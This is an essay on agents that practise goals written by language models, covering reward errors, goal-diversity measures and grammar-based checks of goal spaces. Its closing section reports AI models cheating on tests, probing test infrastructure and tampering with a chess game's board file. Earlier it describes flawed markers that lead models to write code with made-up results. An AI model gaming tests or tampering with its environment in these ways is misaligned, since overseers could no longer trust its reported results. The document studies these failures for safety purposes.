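The learning method is crude. For each goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of commands that has reached it so far, and to reach a larger goal it plays several stored sequences one after another. This works only because the kitchen never changes. Colas and colleagues chose this method to limit the number of attempts, since a run of 10,000 attempts already cost about 240 dollars in language model fees.

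LMA3's effective goal space contains any sentence the language model might write and then judge to be true of some attempt, because no captioner restricts what can count as success. The agent can still do only what the kitchen game allows, but overseers have no list of recognizable outcomes to review beforehand.

### What the kitchen agent learned

In 10,000 attempts, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions. For comparison, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals by hand, mostly by applying each type of action to each suitable object, and trained a baseline agent on them with exact reward functions. These 69 goals are mostly distinct outcomes, whereas the LMA3 total counts distinct wordings, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two.

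Many of LMA3's goals go beyond the hand-written list. Some refer to categories, such as "cook two red ingredients". Others describe a choice, such as putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. A few use abstract words that don't appear in the game, such as "waste food".

The last goal, "waste food", probably came from the relabeller, since the goals the generator produced were all about preparing meals. Once the reward function had confirmed the description, the agent could practise this goal and the generator could build on it.

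Most of the variety also came from the relabeller. Adding the goal generator increased the diversity of goals only slightly. Diversity rose more, and stayed higher, when Colas and colleagues replaced the 11 simple example achievements in the relabeller's prompt with 11 more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time". The agent then found more goals that combined several actions. Whoever writes the examples therefore influences the kinds of goals the agent will pursue, though not any particular goal.

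Colas and colleagues then tested LMA3 on the 69 hand-written goals. It succeeded on 98 per cent of them, against 100 per cent for the baseline agent, which had trained on exactly those goals. LMA3 scored this high only because Colas and colleagues first searched its stored command sequences with the baseline's exact relabelling function. The agent had often done what a goal required without the language model ever describing it that way, so someone who read only its 9,000 descriptions would have underestimated its abilities. A version without the goal generator also scored 98 per cent, so this test gives no evidence that the generator made the agent more capable.

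The comparison leaves out IMAGINE, the agent that invents goals by swapping words. Colas and colleagues argue that it would add nothing in this kitchen. They assume that IMAGINE's partner would describe outcomes in the words of the 69 hand-written goals. Swapping words in those goals would produce either nonsense like "open the parsley" or goals already on the list. IMAGINE would also have to learn its reward function from descriptions, while the baseline has an exact one. They therefore conclude that IMAGINE would be strictly less powerful.

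They did not run this experiment, and their conclusion depends on what they assume about the partner. In Playground, the partner also used general words such as "animal" and "any". IMAGINE could get goals outside the 69 from a partner who described the kitchen with phrases like "cook two red ingredients". It still couldn't produce "waste food" unless the partner had used the word "waste". An overseer might count this limit as an advantage.

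The goals that LMA3's generator composed all had the agent prepare some kind of recipe, and varied only in details such as whether the dish was vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen environment, which offers little to do except cook. But the relabeller identified far more varied goals in the same kitchen, so the generator may be partly responsible.

In the potion-brewing experiment of Molinaro and colleagues, separate runs of the same model were much alike, which gives some support to this second explanation. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words didn't change the conclusion, and prompts to reason step by step or to answer as a university student helped only a little. However, those models chose from a list, and a model that writes its own goals may behave differently.

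Each run of LMA3 found some goals that no other run found. An overseer who read the goals from one run would therefore not know every goal that the next run might practise.

### Errors in the reward function

A reward function can fail to reward a success (a false negative) or reward a failure (a false positive). Du and colleagues measured both for their trained captioner. On average it missed 11 per cent of achievements. It missed every case of "chop grass", because people had described the result, a collected sapling, and the similarity score didn't connect the two phrases. False positives were common where achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". For instance, an agent that chopped a tree was also likely to earn the reward for "chop grass". The agent performed worse with this captioner, but still fairly well.

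In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested cosine similarity in more demanding conditions, using vision-language models, which compare video or images of the agent's behaviour with a written instruction. These models gave high scores even when the researchers negated the instruction, swapped the order of its steps or cut the behaviour off halfway. An agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it could therefore earn a high reward for doing the repair first. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

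Huang and colleagues also tested a variant of ELLM in the original Crafter, without Du and colleagues' changes to the game. They replaced the language model's suggestions with expert instructions, so the goals were good. The agent scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for plain reinforcement learning and 19.7 for a method that seeks novelty. Because the reward function was unreliable, the agent did worse with good goals than with none. Du and colleagues' main experiments used captions taken directly from the game's data, so this doesn't overturn their result. But it suggests that ELLM's success depended heavily on such captions, which a robot in a real kitchen would lack.

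LMA3's reward function uses a written record instead of comparing vectors, and it handles order and combinations better. To measure its errors, Colas and colleagues had people label 100 attempts, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The language model misjudged 9 per cent of each group, so it accepted about four failures. With so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent.

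LMA3's learning method may make those errors matter more. The agent keeps the shortest sequence for each goal, so a failed sequence that the model mistakes for a success will replace a correct one whenever it is shorter. A sequence can be both shorter and wrong because it stops too early. The relabeller's prompt contains an error of this kind. A worked example gives step 84 as the point where the player cut a potato, but in the record the player sliced it at step 85. An agent that stored the commands up to step 84 would pick up the potato and never cut it.

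The errors are also likely to repeat. Colas and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero for the reward function, so a similar record and goal will usually get the same verdict. The same model writes the relabeller's descriptions and then checks them, so a mistake in a description may also pass the check.

Consistent errors in marking can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small language models on arithmetic and planted mistakes in the program that marked the answers. Random mistakes only slowed learning, even when the program accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. But when it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", they began writing code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

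The overall error rate did not predict which of these would happen. Egashira and colleagues compared a marker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer with one that accepted them on one side only. The second marker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. LMA3 stores command sequences and doesn't train a network, so these findings don't transfer to it directly. But they do mean that people can learn little about safety from a figure like 9 per cent unless they also know which failures the reward function accepts.

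Designers can reduce false positives by requiring more certainty before counting a task as complete. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether a robot has completed its task. The model's simple yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. With a stricter threshold, the robot may get no credit for some real successes, but Huang and colleagues found that these missed rewards did less harm than false ones.

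Using an accurate marker occasionally can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect marker on one training step in ten, models that would otherwise have stalled mostly recovered. In the "python" case, one step in ten wasn't enough, and they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. A program can mark arithmetic perfectly, but a goal like "tidy up the kitchen" might need a person to mark it.

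## Whether free-text goals make agents more capable

The main argument for free-text goals is about ability. Pieced together from several sources, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generally capable agent must keep meeting goals that are new to it and that it can learn from.
2. A bounded goal space eventually runs out of such goals.
3. A language model can go on supplying them.
4. A generally capable agent therefore needs goals that a language model writes freely.

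The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because there are other ways to avoid running out. A grammar with the rule "GOAL then GOAL" contains infinitely many goals, and a designer can also keep the goals fixed and change the environment. Free text can be finite too, since a language model that chooses from 50,000 words and stops after twenty can write only about 10⁹⁴ goals. The practical question is whether an agent would ever reach these limits, and what it would fail to learn if it did.

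### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. These can be goals, aircraft designs, game strategies or anything else the observer can study.

The observer studies the first t products and then predicts product number T, which comes later. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The two conditions are:

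- novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)];
- learnability: for every t, t′ and T with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying the history will always meet a later product that is even harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the history makes any given later product easier to predict.

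A television showing random static is learnable but not open-ended, because nothing new appears once an observer has worked out how the dots are distributed. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays novel, but it isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help an observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from it, or for an alien expert, who would find nothing new in it. Open-endedness also depends on the time span, since a system can produce output that is both new and learnable for a month and then stop.

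If the products are the goals themselves, a finite list can't stay open-ended forever. Suppose an observer makes one fixed forecast for the kitchen robot with 240 goals. Each goal produces one forecast error, so there are at most 240 different errors. Once the goal with the largest error has come up, no later goal can produce a larger one, and the novelty condition fails.

But an agent's behaviour can stay novel even if its goal stays the same. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. Its only goal was to win, yet it kept finding strategies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. A fixed goal was therefore enough for open-endedness in Go, though Hughes and colleagues add that AlphaGo's ability is narrow rather than general.

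### Whether general ability requires endless novelty

Hughes and colleagues make their claim about superhuman intelligence, which by definition can do a wide range of tasks better than any person. Such a system would have to make discoveries that are new to people. They argue that it could not do this by learning from a fixed body of data, and would have to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

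This argument is less convincing for agents with more modest tasks. A household robot could cope well with unfamiliar kitchens without ever doing anything surprising. How much novelty an agent needs depends on what its owner wants it to do.

Even in research, agents have achieved a good deal without choosing their main goals. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) credits systems that work on open scientific problems with great progress. In these systems, people still supply the problem and the measure of success, and both stay fixed. The agent chooses only smaller goals within them, such as which candidate solution to inspect next. The paper argues that agents should eventually formulate problems themselves, which may be necessary for some discoveries.

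### Fixed goals in changing worlds

XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world built at DeepMind, is a test of how much variety a fixed vocabulary can provide. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, made its goals from about 200 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a purple sphere is near the opponent. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of conditions that must hold together. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else be near the yellow one while watching an opponent who isn't holding it. If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when condition j of option i holds in state s, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

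r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The reward equals 1 whenever all the conditions in at least one option are met. Stooke and colleagues count more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three conditions each. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and other players add variety.

The layout can change what an agent has to do to reach a goal. Suppose the goal is to be near the purple sphere. If the agent starts beside the sphere, it only has to stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the agent has to search for it, and if the sphere is rolling away, the agent has to intercept it.

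The agent learns nothing from most random combinations of goal and world, so a program filters them. It keeps a task if a player that acts at random does badly on it and the agent reliably beats that player but seldom scores highly. As the agent improves, different tasks pass the filter. Removing the filter cut performance near the bottom of the agent's range of scores by about 65 per cent.

The final agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on, and on every test task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, because the agent only had to satisfy the goal for a moment. In one test, it had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, although its training worlds had always provided a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed it.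 Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been just a habit for when the agent was stuck. Even so, a goal written in the same vocabulary as the training goals had led to a new behaviour.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand with rules about how objects interact. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by other objects when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. The extended world has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

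The researchers gave their Adaptive Agent (AdA) 30 new hand-designed tasks. AdA kept a memory of its earlier tries at a task, but its network didn't change between tries. Its scores improved over repeated tries about as quickly as those of human players. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks that were hardest for them.

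AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand. Even a vast goal space can therefore give an agent hardly any practice at an important skill. For example, the kitchen robot could have a million goals about moving crockery and never learn to prop a door open with a chair.

Hughes and colleagues cite AdA as evidence that agents can exhaust a bounded task space. They write that its behaviour stopped becoming much more novel after about a month of training, and attribute this to the limits of both task richness and network size. But AdA can't have exhausted its tasks, since a pool of 25 billion is less than one in 10²⁹ of those available. If the tasks caused the plateau, it was because they had become too similar. Allowing more ways to word a goal would help only if it led to different kinds of behaviour,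 and a richer set of world rules might do that without free text.

A large goal space is useful only if the agent can find the goals it is ready to learn. Gaven and colleagues studied this problem in the text world Little-Zoo, using MAGELLAN, their method for predicting learning progress. They trained an agent on 25,000 goals, of which only about 25 were of the hardest kind, growing a carnivore. MAGELLAN uses a language model to estimate success. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing one plant also raises the estimate for growing others.

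The predictions worked even for goals that the agent had never practised. The average error in predicted success rates was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracks each goal separately and 0.09 for one that relies on groups drawn up by experts. The error was much higher, at 0.30, for goals involving carnivores. So a language model can help an agent explore a fixed goal space without writing any of the goals.

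The same experiment gives some support to the claim that agents run out of things to learn in a bounded goal space. By the end of training, the agent had mastered every category of goal, so it had little left to learn in Little-Zoo. The agent used a small model, with 248 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

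### What language models choose to do

Hughes and colleagues also hope that language models have absorbed human judgement about which goals are interesting. But by their definition of open-endedness, a model trained on a fixed body of text can't be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned to predict that text. They suggest that the model could get around this limit by combining ideas in response to new information, if something outside the model checks the results.

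In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent choose its own programming tasks, and it chose unoriginal ones. The agent could read and write files and keep notes from one run to the next, and its instructions encouraged it to be curious. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and programs that checked for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. It also wrote several programs that checked for perfect numbers and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the text that language models learn from.

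Some of the repetition occurred because the agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task along with its actions and their results. Users could also ask for more novel tasks, but the agent didn't save their requests, so the effect soon wore off.

These are qualitative observations of Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters that had probably never been trained to invent tasks. Nachkov and colleagues expect such training to help.

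Stronger models do more varied things. In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers put coding assistants in control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The main experiment consisted of 13 separate 30-hour runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. The island reset every hour, and the agent kept only its files. The agents climbed hills, built towers, tested the island's physics and invented versions of bowling and basketball. A language model that rated the runs for playful behaviour gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

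Some agents still settled into a routine. One spent its second 15 hours laying a different pattern on the ground each hour. Another drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

The agents' chosen activities were often useful later. The researchers gave the agents four tasks and compared their results with those of fresh copies that had never seen the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh ones. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones. Six experienced agents had also discovered that a block flies higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the simulator's designers hadn't known.

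Experience could also hurt performance, because the agents learned only by writing notes and some of the notes were wrong. One agent had noted that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can find worthwhile things to do on its own, but not that free choice is better than a list, because the fresh agents had no practice. A fairer comparison would have given the fresh agents 30 hours of assigned tasks.

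### New wordings and new behaviours

The simplest way to measure how varied an agent's goals are is to count different sentences, but paraphrases inflate that count, as they did for LMA3. Counting different verbs removes some of the repetition, but it gives a verb used once the same weight as a verb used a thousand times.

Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, take frequency into account. If pᵢ is the share of goals that belong to kind i, the Hill number of order q is

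D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, the formula gives the number of kinds. Larger values of q give rare kinds less weight. At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so researchers use the value it approaches, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the choices. The result is the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse.

Suppose three kitchen robots each practise 100 goals:

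| Robot | Goals practised | Different verbs | Hill number of order 1, by verb | Hill number of order 1, by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wash, open, stack and slice, 25 times each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | wash 97 times; open, stack and slice once each | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | wash, rinse, clean and scrub the same mug, 25 times each | 4 | 4 | 1 |

For A and B, each verb leads to a different outcome, while all of C's goals end with the same clean mug. Counting verbs can't distinguish the robots. The Hill number by verb shows that B's practice is narrow, but detecting C's narrow practice requires a measure based on outcomes.

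Measuring outcomes is straightforward in XLand, where Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the share of possible combinations of conditions in which one goal earns a reward and the other doesn't. Two goals at distance zero are the same goal in different words. For example, "see a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold a yellow cube" are the same goal because both are always satisfied. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to write nine conditions in a row, but by Stooke and colleagues' formula these make at most 2.3 × 10¹⁸ different goals, so more than 99 per cent of the wordings are redundant even in a formal grammar.

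Free text has no fixed set of conditions to compare, so researchers have to decide which behaviours count as the same. The island study used a language model to sort activities into a fixed list of categories, and notes that this list limits how much variety it could detect. The agent that drew 25 figures did 25 different things if activities are counted by subject, but only one if they are counted by type.

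Variety in goals is also an imperfect guide to ability. In the potion-brewing game of Molinaro and colleagues, people's choices had an average entropy of 1.67, which corresponds to a Hill number of 5.3 out of a possible six, and most of the models had lower entropy. GPT-5 succeeded more often than people when choosing its own goals, but its score dropped sharply in a surprise test on all the potions because it had mostly repeated recipes it already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose less evenly than people, yet its score on the same test was nearly perfect. It had practised every recipe enough to learn it, so choosing more evenly would have helped it little.

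### Training on tasks that a model proposes

Some recent systems also train an agent's network on tasks that a language model has proposed. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. For self-improvement, one Gemini model sets the tasks and another rates video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own rated attempts.

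The team first tried this in ASKA, a survival game new to the agent, using a fixed set of tasks such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average rating was higher than experienced human players'. The same Gemini-based judge had scored the training attempts, so these ratings could partly reflect the agent learning what that judge scores highly.

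In the second experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. The team told it to focus on skills that matter for progress in the game, such as crafting and building, and it had information about where the agent was weak. The agent struggled with crafting because ASKA's menu was unlike any it had trained on, so Gemini set more crafting tasks, and the agent learned to use the menu. When people then gave the agent instructions as it played, it got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour.

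That test relied on visible progress in the game, so it is more convincing than the judge's ratings. But the team didn't run the same test on the agent trained on fixed tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from letting Gemini choose the tasks. XLand's filter also adjusts tasks to the agent's progress, so directing practice towards weak skills doesn't require free text.

A third experiment used photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. The agent trained in urban scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes where it had never practised. Here too, skills learned on a given set of tasks carried over to new surroundings.

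*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) compares its approach more directly with other training methods. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model) writes new training levels as program code. Agents trained on these levels earned 17 per cent more reward on average than agents trained by leading earlier methods, and had some success at tasks where those methods failed completely. Foundation models that were better at reasoning produced better training. This supports the view that models can supply material worth learning from, and that they will get better at it. But the model supplied levels written in code, rather than goals, so the result doesn't show that goals need to be in free text.

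ELLM and LMA3 still provide the closest comparisons between free-text goals and a fixed list, and neither did better than an agent trained on a hand-written list. Both tests favoured the list because people had also decided which outcomes would count. An agent that learned something valuable outside the list would have received no credit.

None of these studies fairly compared goals from a grammar with free-text goals. A fair experiment would train two copies of one agent for the same number of attempts, one on goals from a large grammar with a filter like XLand's and the other on goals from a current language model. It would then test both copies on tasks written by people who had seen neither set of goals.

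## Checking every possible goal before the agent runs

Whatever a fixed vocabulary costs in ability, it lets people examine an agent's goals before the agent pursues any of them. How much they can learn this way depends on four properties of the goal space:

- It is finite if it contains a limited number of goals.
- It is enumerable in practice if people can write out all the goals and read them.
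- It is checkable by a program if a program can establish, for all the goals at once, whether any of them breaks a stated rule.
- It is safe if the agent can pursue any of the goals, in any situation it will meet, without causing unacceptable harm.

If people can read a goal space in full, it is finite and a program can go through it too. But some finite goal spaces are too large for people to read in full, even if a program can go through them. The table shows this difference across four goal spaces.

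| Goal space | Number of goals | Finite | Enumerable in practice | Checkable by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps for a small kitchen robot | 150 | yes | yes | yes |
| BabyAI's instructions | 2.48 × 10¹⁹ | yes | no | yes |
| Chains of kitchen steps of any length | infinite | no | no | yes |
| Language-model sentences of up to twenty words | about 10⁹⁴ | yes | no | yes, but to no purpose |

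The check is pointless in the last row because a language model can write almost any sentence, including the forbidden ones.

The table has no column for safety because the wording of the goals doesn't determine whether they are safe to pursue. A list containing only "heat the spray can" is finite, readable and checkable, but the robot still shouldn't pursue that goal. A robot that stacks foam blocks could have infinitely many goals without ever hurting anyone.

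### Reading the list

Suppose a kitchen robot's goals all follow the template "VERB the OBJECT at the PLACE". It has three verbs (heat, wipe and leave), ten objects (pan, kettle, soup, mug, plate, bread, knife, towel, spray can and toy) and five places (stove, sink, counter, table and doorway). That makes 3 × 10 × 5 = 150 goals. At ten seconds each, one person can read them all in 25 minutes and strike out "heat the spray can at the stove".

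If the robot can also join goals with "then", it has 150² = 22,500 two-step goals, which would take 62.5 hours to read. The 3,375,000 three-step goals would take 9,375 hours, or about four and a half years of 40-hour weeks, and a reader would start to miss things long before finishing.

Checking each step separately can miss harm, because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful in sequence. "Leave the towel at the stove" is fine while the stove is off, and "heat the pan at the stove" is fine when nothing is lying next to the pan, but doing one after the other could start a fire.

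A reader could save time by checking only the 6,300 pairs of steps that share an object or a place, which would take 17.5 hours. These include the towel and the pan, and also "heat the pan at the stove then leave the pan at the table", which puts a hot pan where people sit. But they leave out "heat the soup at the stove then wipe the plate at the sink", which has the robot walk away from a lit stove. Its two steps share no object or place.

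### What a program can check

A program can deal with chains of any length if the goals come from a context-free grammar. In such a grammar, every rule replaces a single placeholder, regardless of the symbols next to it. The robot's grammar is of this kind:

- GOAL → STEP
- GOAL → GOAL then GOAL
- STEP → VERB the OBJECT at the PLACE

The program also needs a description of what to forbid. The simplest useful kind is a regular pattern, which a program can recognize by reading a sentence once from left to right and remembering only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Three states are enough for the towel:

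- state 0: the towel isn't at the stove;
- state 1: the towel is at the stove;
- state 2: the robot has heated something at the stove while the towel was there.

Reading starts in state 0. "Leave the towel at the stove" changes the state to 1. From there, leaving the towel somewhere else changes it back to 0, and heating anything at the stove changes it to 2, where it stays. A sentence that ends in state 2 is forbidden, however many other steps separate the two actions.

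A program can check whether a context-free grammar can produce any sentence that matches a regular pattern. This problem is decidable, meaning that the program can always stop with the right answer. It first combines the grammar and the pattern into a new grammar, then tests whether the new grammar can produce any sentence. *Parsing as Intersection* (Grune and Jacobs, 2008) traces the result behind the first step to a 1961 proof by Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir.

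*The intersection of a CFG and a FSA* describes how to build the combined grammar. (The abbreviations stand for a context-free grammar and a finite-state automaton, the device that recognizes a regular pattern.) Each placeholder splits into several versions, one for each pair of starting and finishing states. GOAL(0→2), for example, stands for any goal that takes the reading from state 0 to state 2. With three states there are nine versions of GOAL. The rule "GOAL → GOAL then GOAL" becomes 27 rules of the form

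GOAL(p→q) → GOAL(p→r) then GOAL(r→q)

with one rule for each choice of p, q and r. The second goal has to start in the state where the first one finished.

The textbook by Smith (2024), *Theory of Computing*, gives a simple way to test whether a grammar can produce anything. The program marks all the ordinary words, then marks any placeholder that has a replacement made up entirely of marked symbols, and repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. For the towel, it runs as follows:

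1. It marks STEP(0→1), because "leave the towel at the stove" is such a step.
2. It marks STEP(1→2), because "heat the pan at the stove" is such a step.
3. It marks GOAL(0→1) and GOAL(1→2), since a single step can be a goal.
4. It marks GOAL(0→2), since a goal of the first kind can come before one of the second.

GOAL(0→2) covers exactly the forbidden goals, so its mark means that the robot could set itself one. If the designer deletes "leave the towel at the stove" and keeps the other 149 steps, no step leads from state 0 to state 1, so GOAL(0→2) never gets a mark. This proves that none of the infinitely many remaining goals matches the pattern, without the program having to list them. The program always finishes because the number of placeholders is finite.

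Larger patterns need more computing, but the method is the same. A pattern with 100 states would turn the joining rule into a million rules, which an ordinary computer can handle, and a designer with fifty separate patterns can check them one at a time. A program can also check whether a grammar produces finitely many sentences. Cappello's *Chapter 8*, from a set of lecture notes on formal languages, does this by tidying up the grammar and drawing an arrow from each placeholder to the placeholders in its replacements. If the arrows form a loop, as they do when GOAL appears in its own replacement, the grammar produces infinitely many sentences.

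However, the proof rules out only sentences that match the designer's pattern. "Wipe the towel at the stove" is still among the 149 steps, and the robot may well leave the towel there afterward. The program did not flag this step because the designer described the danger with the word "leave".

### Where the guarantee ends

A program with a fixed number of states can't check some rules. Suppose the robot can open containers nested to any depth, such as a box inside a drawer inside a cupboard, and a designer wants to describe plans that close them all in reverse order. The program would have to remember every container that is still open, and there is no limit to how many that could be. A context-free grammar can describe these plans, but the designer then has two grammars, one for the robot's goals and one for the pattern, and needs to know whether any sentence belongs to both.

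That question is undecidable. No program can answer it correctly for every pair of context-free grammars. Hoogeboom, in *Undecidable Problems for Context-free Grammars*, proves this with a puzzle called the Post correspondence problem. The puzzle gives two numbered lists of letter strings and asks for a sequence of numbers that spells the same text from both lists. For example:

| Number | First list | Second list |
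|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | bb | b |

The sequence 1, 2 spells "abb" from either list, so it solves this puzzle. Some other puzzles have no solution, and no program can determine for every puzzle whether it has one.

Hoogeboom turns each list into a grammar. Each sentence in the grammar is a text, a dividing mark and the numbers that spelled the text, in reverse order. Both grammars in the example can produce "abb#21". Every sentence that both grammars can produce gives a solution to the puzzle, and every solution gives such a sentence. A program that could always determine whether two grammars overlap could therefore solve every such puzzle, which no program can do. The proof uses very simple grammars, with at most one placeholder in each replacement, so simplifying the grammars a little wouldn't help.

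Undecidability rules out a general method for checking whether two grammars overlap, but a program may still settle the question for the two grammars a designer actually has. A program can also generate sentences from one grammar and test each against the other. Smith shows that a program can always determine whether a grammar produces a given sentence. This search will eventually find a common sentence if the grammars overlap. If they don't, and the first grammar produces infinitely many sentences, the search runs forever without giving the designer an answer.

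Designers can avoid the problem by setting limits. If the kitchen has ten containers and the robot may have at most three open at once, there are 821 possible sequences of open containers. A regular pattern with about that many states can track them, so the first method works again. Context-sensitive grammars are harder to make checkable. A single one can describe the overlap between two context-free grammars, so even whether it produces any sentence is undecidable.

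### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist permits only the goals on it, while a blocklist permits every goal except those on it. The choice hardly matters at first for the 150 single steps, because the reader approves or rejects every one. It matters when the designer adds an eleventh object, such as a battery, which creates 15 new goals, including "heat the battery at the stove". A blocklist permits all 15 until someone objects to them, while an allowlist permits none until someone has read them, which takes two and a half minutes.

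When the robot can chain steps, an allowlist of single steps gives much less protection. Leaving the towel at the stove and heating the pan there could both be on the list, and the robot could then combine them. An allowlist of pairs would prevent this, but someone would have to spend the 62.5 hours reading them. A blocklist of dangerous pairs is quicker to write, but it covers only the dangers someone has thought of. It also misses a listed pair if the robot does something else between the two steps, such as wiping a mug, unless the designer writes the pair as a pattern that allows for steps in between.

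An allowlist can also be a pattern. A designer could allow only the pan, the kettle and the soup in steps at the stove. This removes 21 of the 150 steps, including every one that brings the towel to the stove. It also keeps the bread and the toy away, even if the designer never thought about fire. However, it prevents the robot from wiping a knife at the stove, which would have been harmless. The unattended soup needs a separate rule about the order of steps.

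A program can check a grammar against either kind of pattern. For an allowlist, it tests whether the grammar can produce anything outside the permitted pattern. Hoogeboom shows that this is decidable, so a designer can always confirm that a grammar stays within its allowlist. It is undecidable whether the grammar can produce everything the pattern permits, so the designer may be unable to find out whether the grammar leaves out useful goals that the allowlist would have permitted.

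Some evidence about blocklists comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 language models on 23 computer-security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

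A blocklist of goals should be more reliable than the study's instructions, because a model can ignore an instruction but a goal generator can't propose a sentence that a program has removed from its grammar. The strictest instructions also combined a list with a threat, so the study doesn't show how much the list achieved by itself. Still, the change in methods is what one would expect when a list blocks some ways of reaching a goal and leaves others open. The study didn't include an allowlist for comparison.

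### Harm that the wording doesn't show

All of these checks apply to the sentences that state goals. Even if they cover the whole effective goal space, including any goals that relabelling adds, they don't show how the agent will reach a goal, what else will change in the process, or what the words in the goal will refer to when the agent runs.

An agent can pursue an innocent goal by unacceptable means, and a review of its possible goals can miss this. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. No reviewer would have rejected that goal, but OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried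 to tamper in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

The researchers had made an honest win practically impossible, which probably encouraged cheating, and both models are now old. The AI security company Gray Swan has more recent results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

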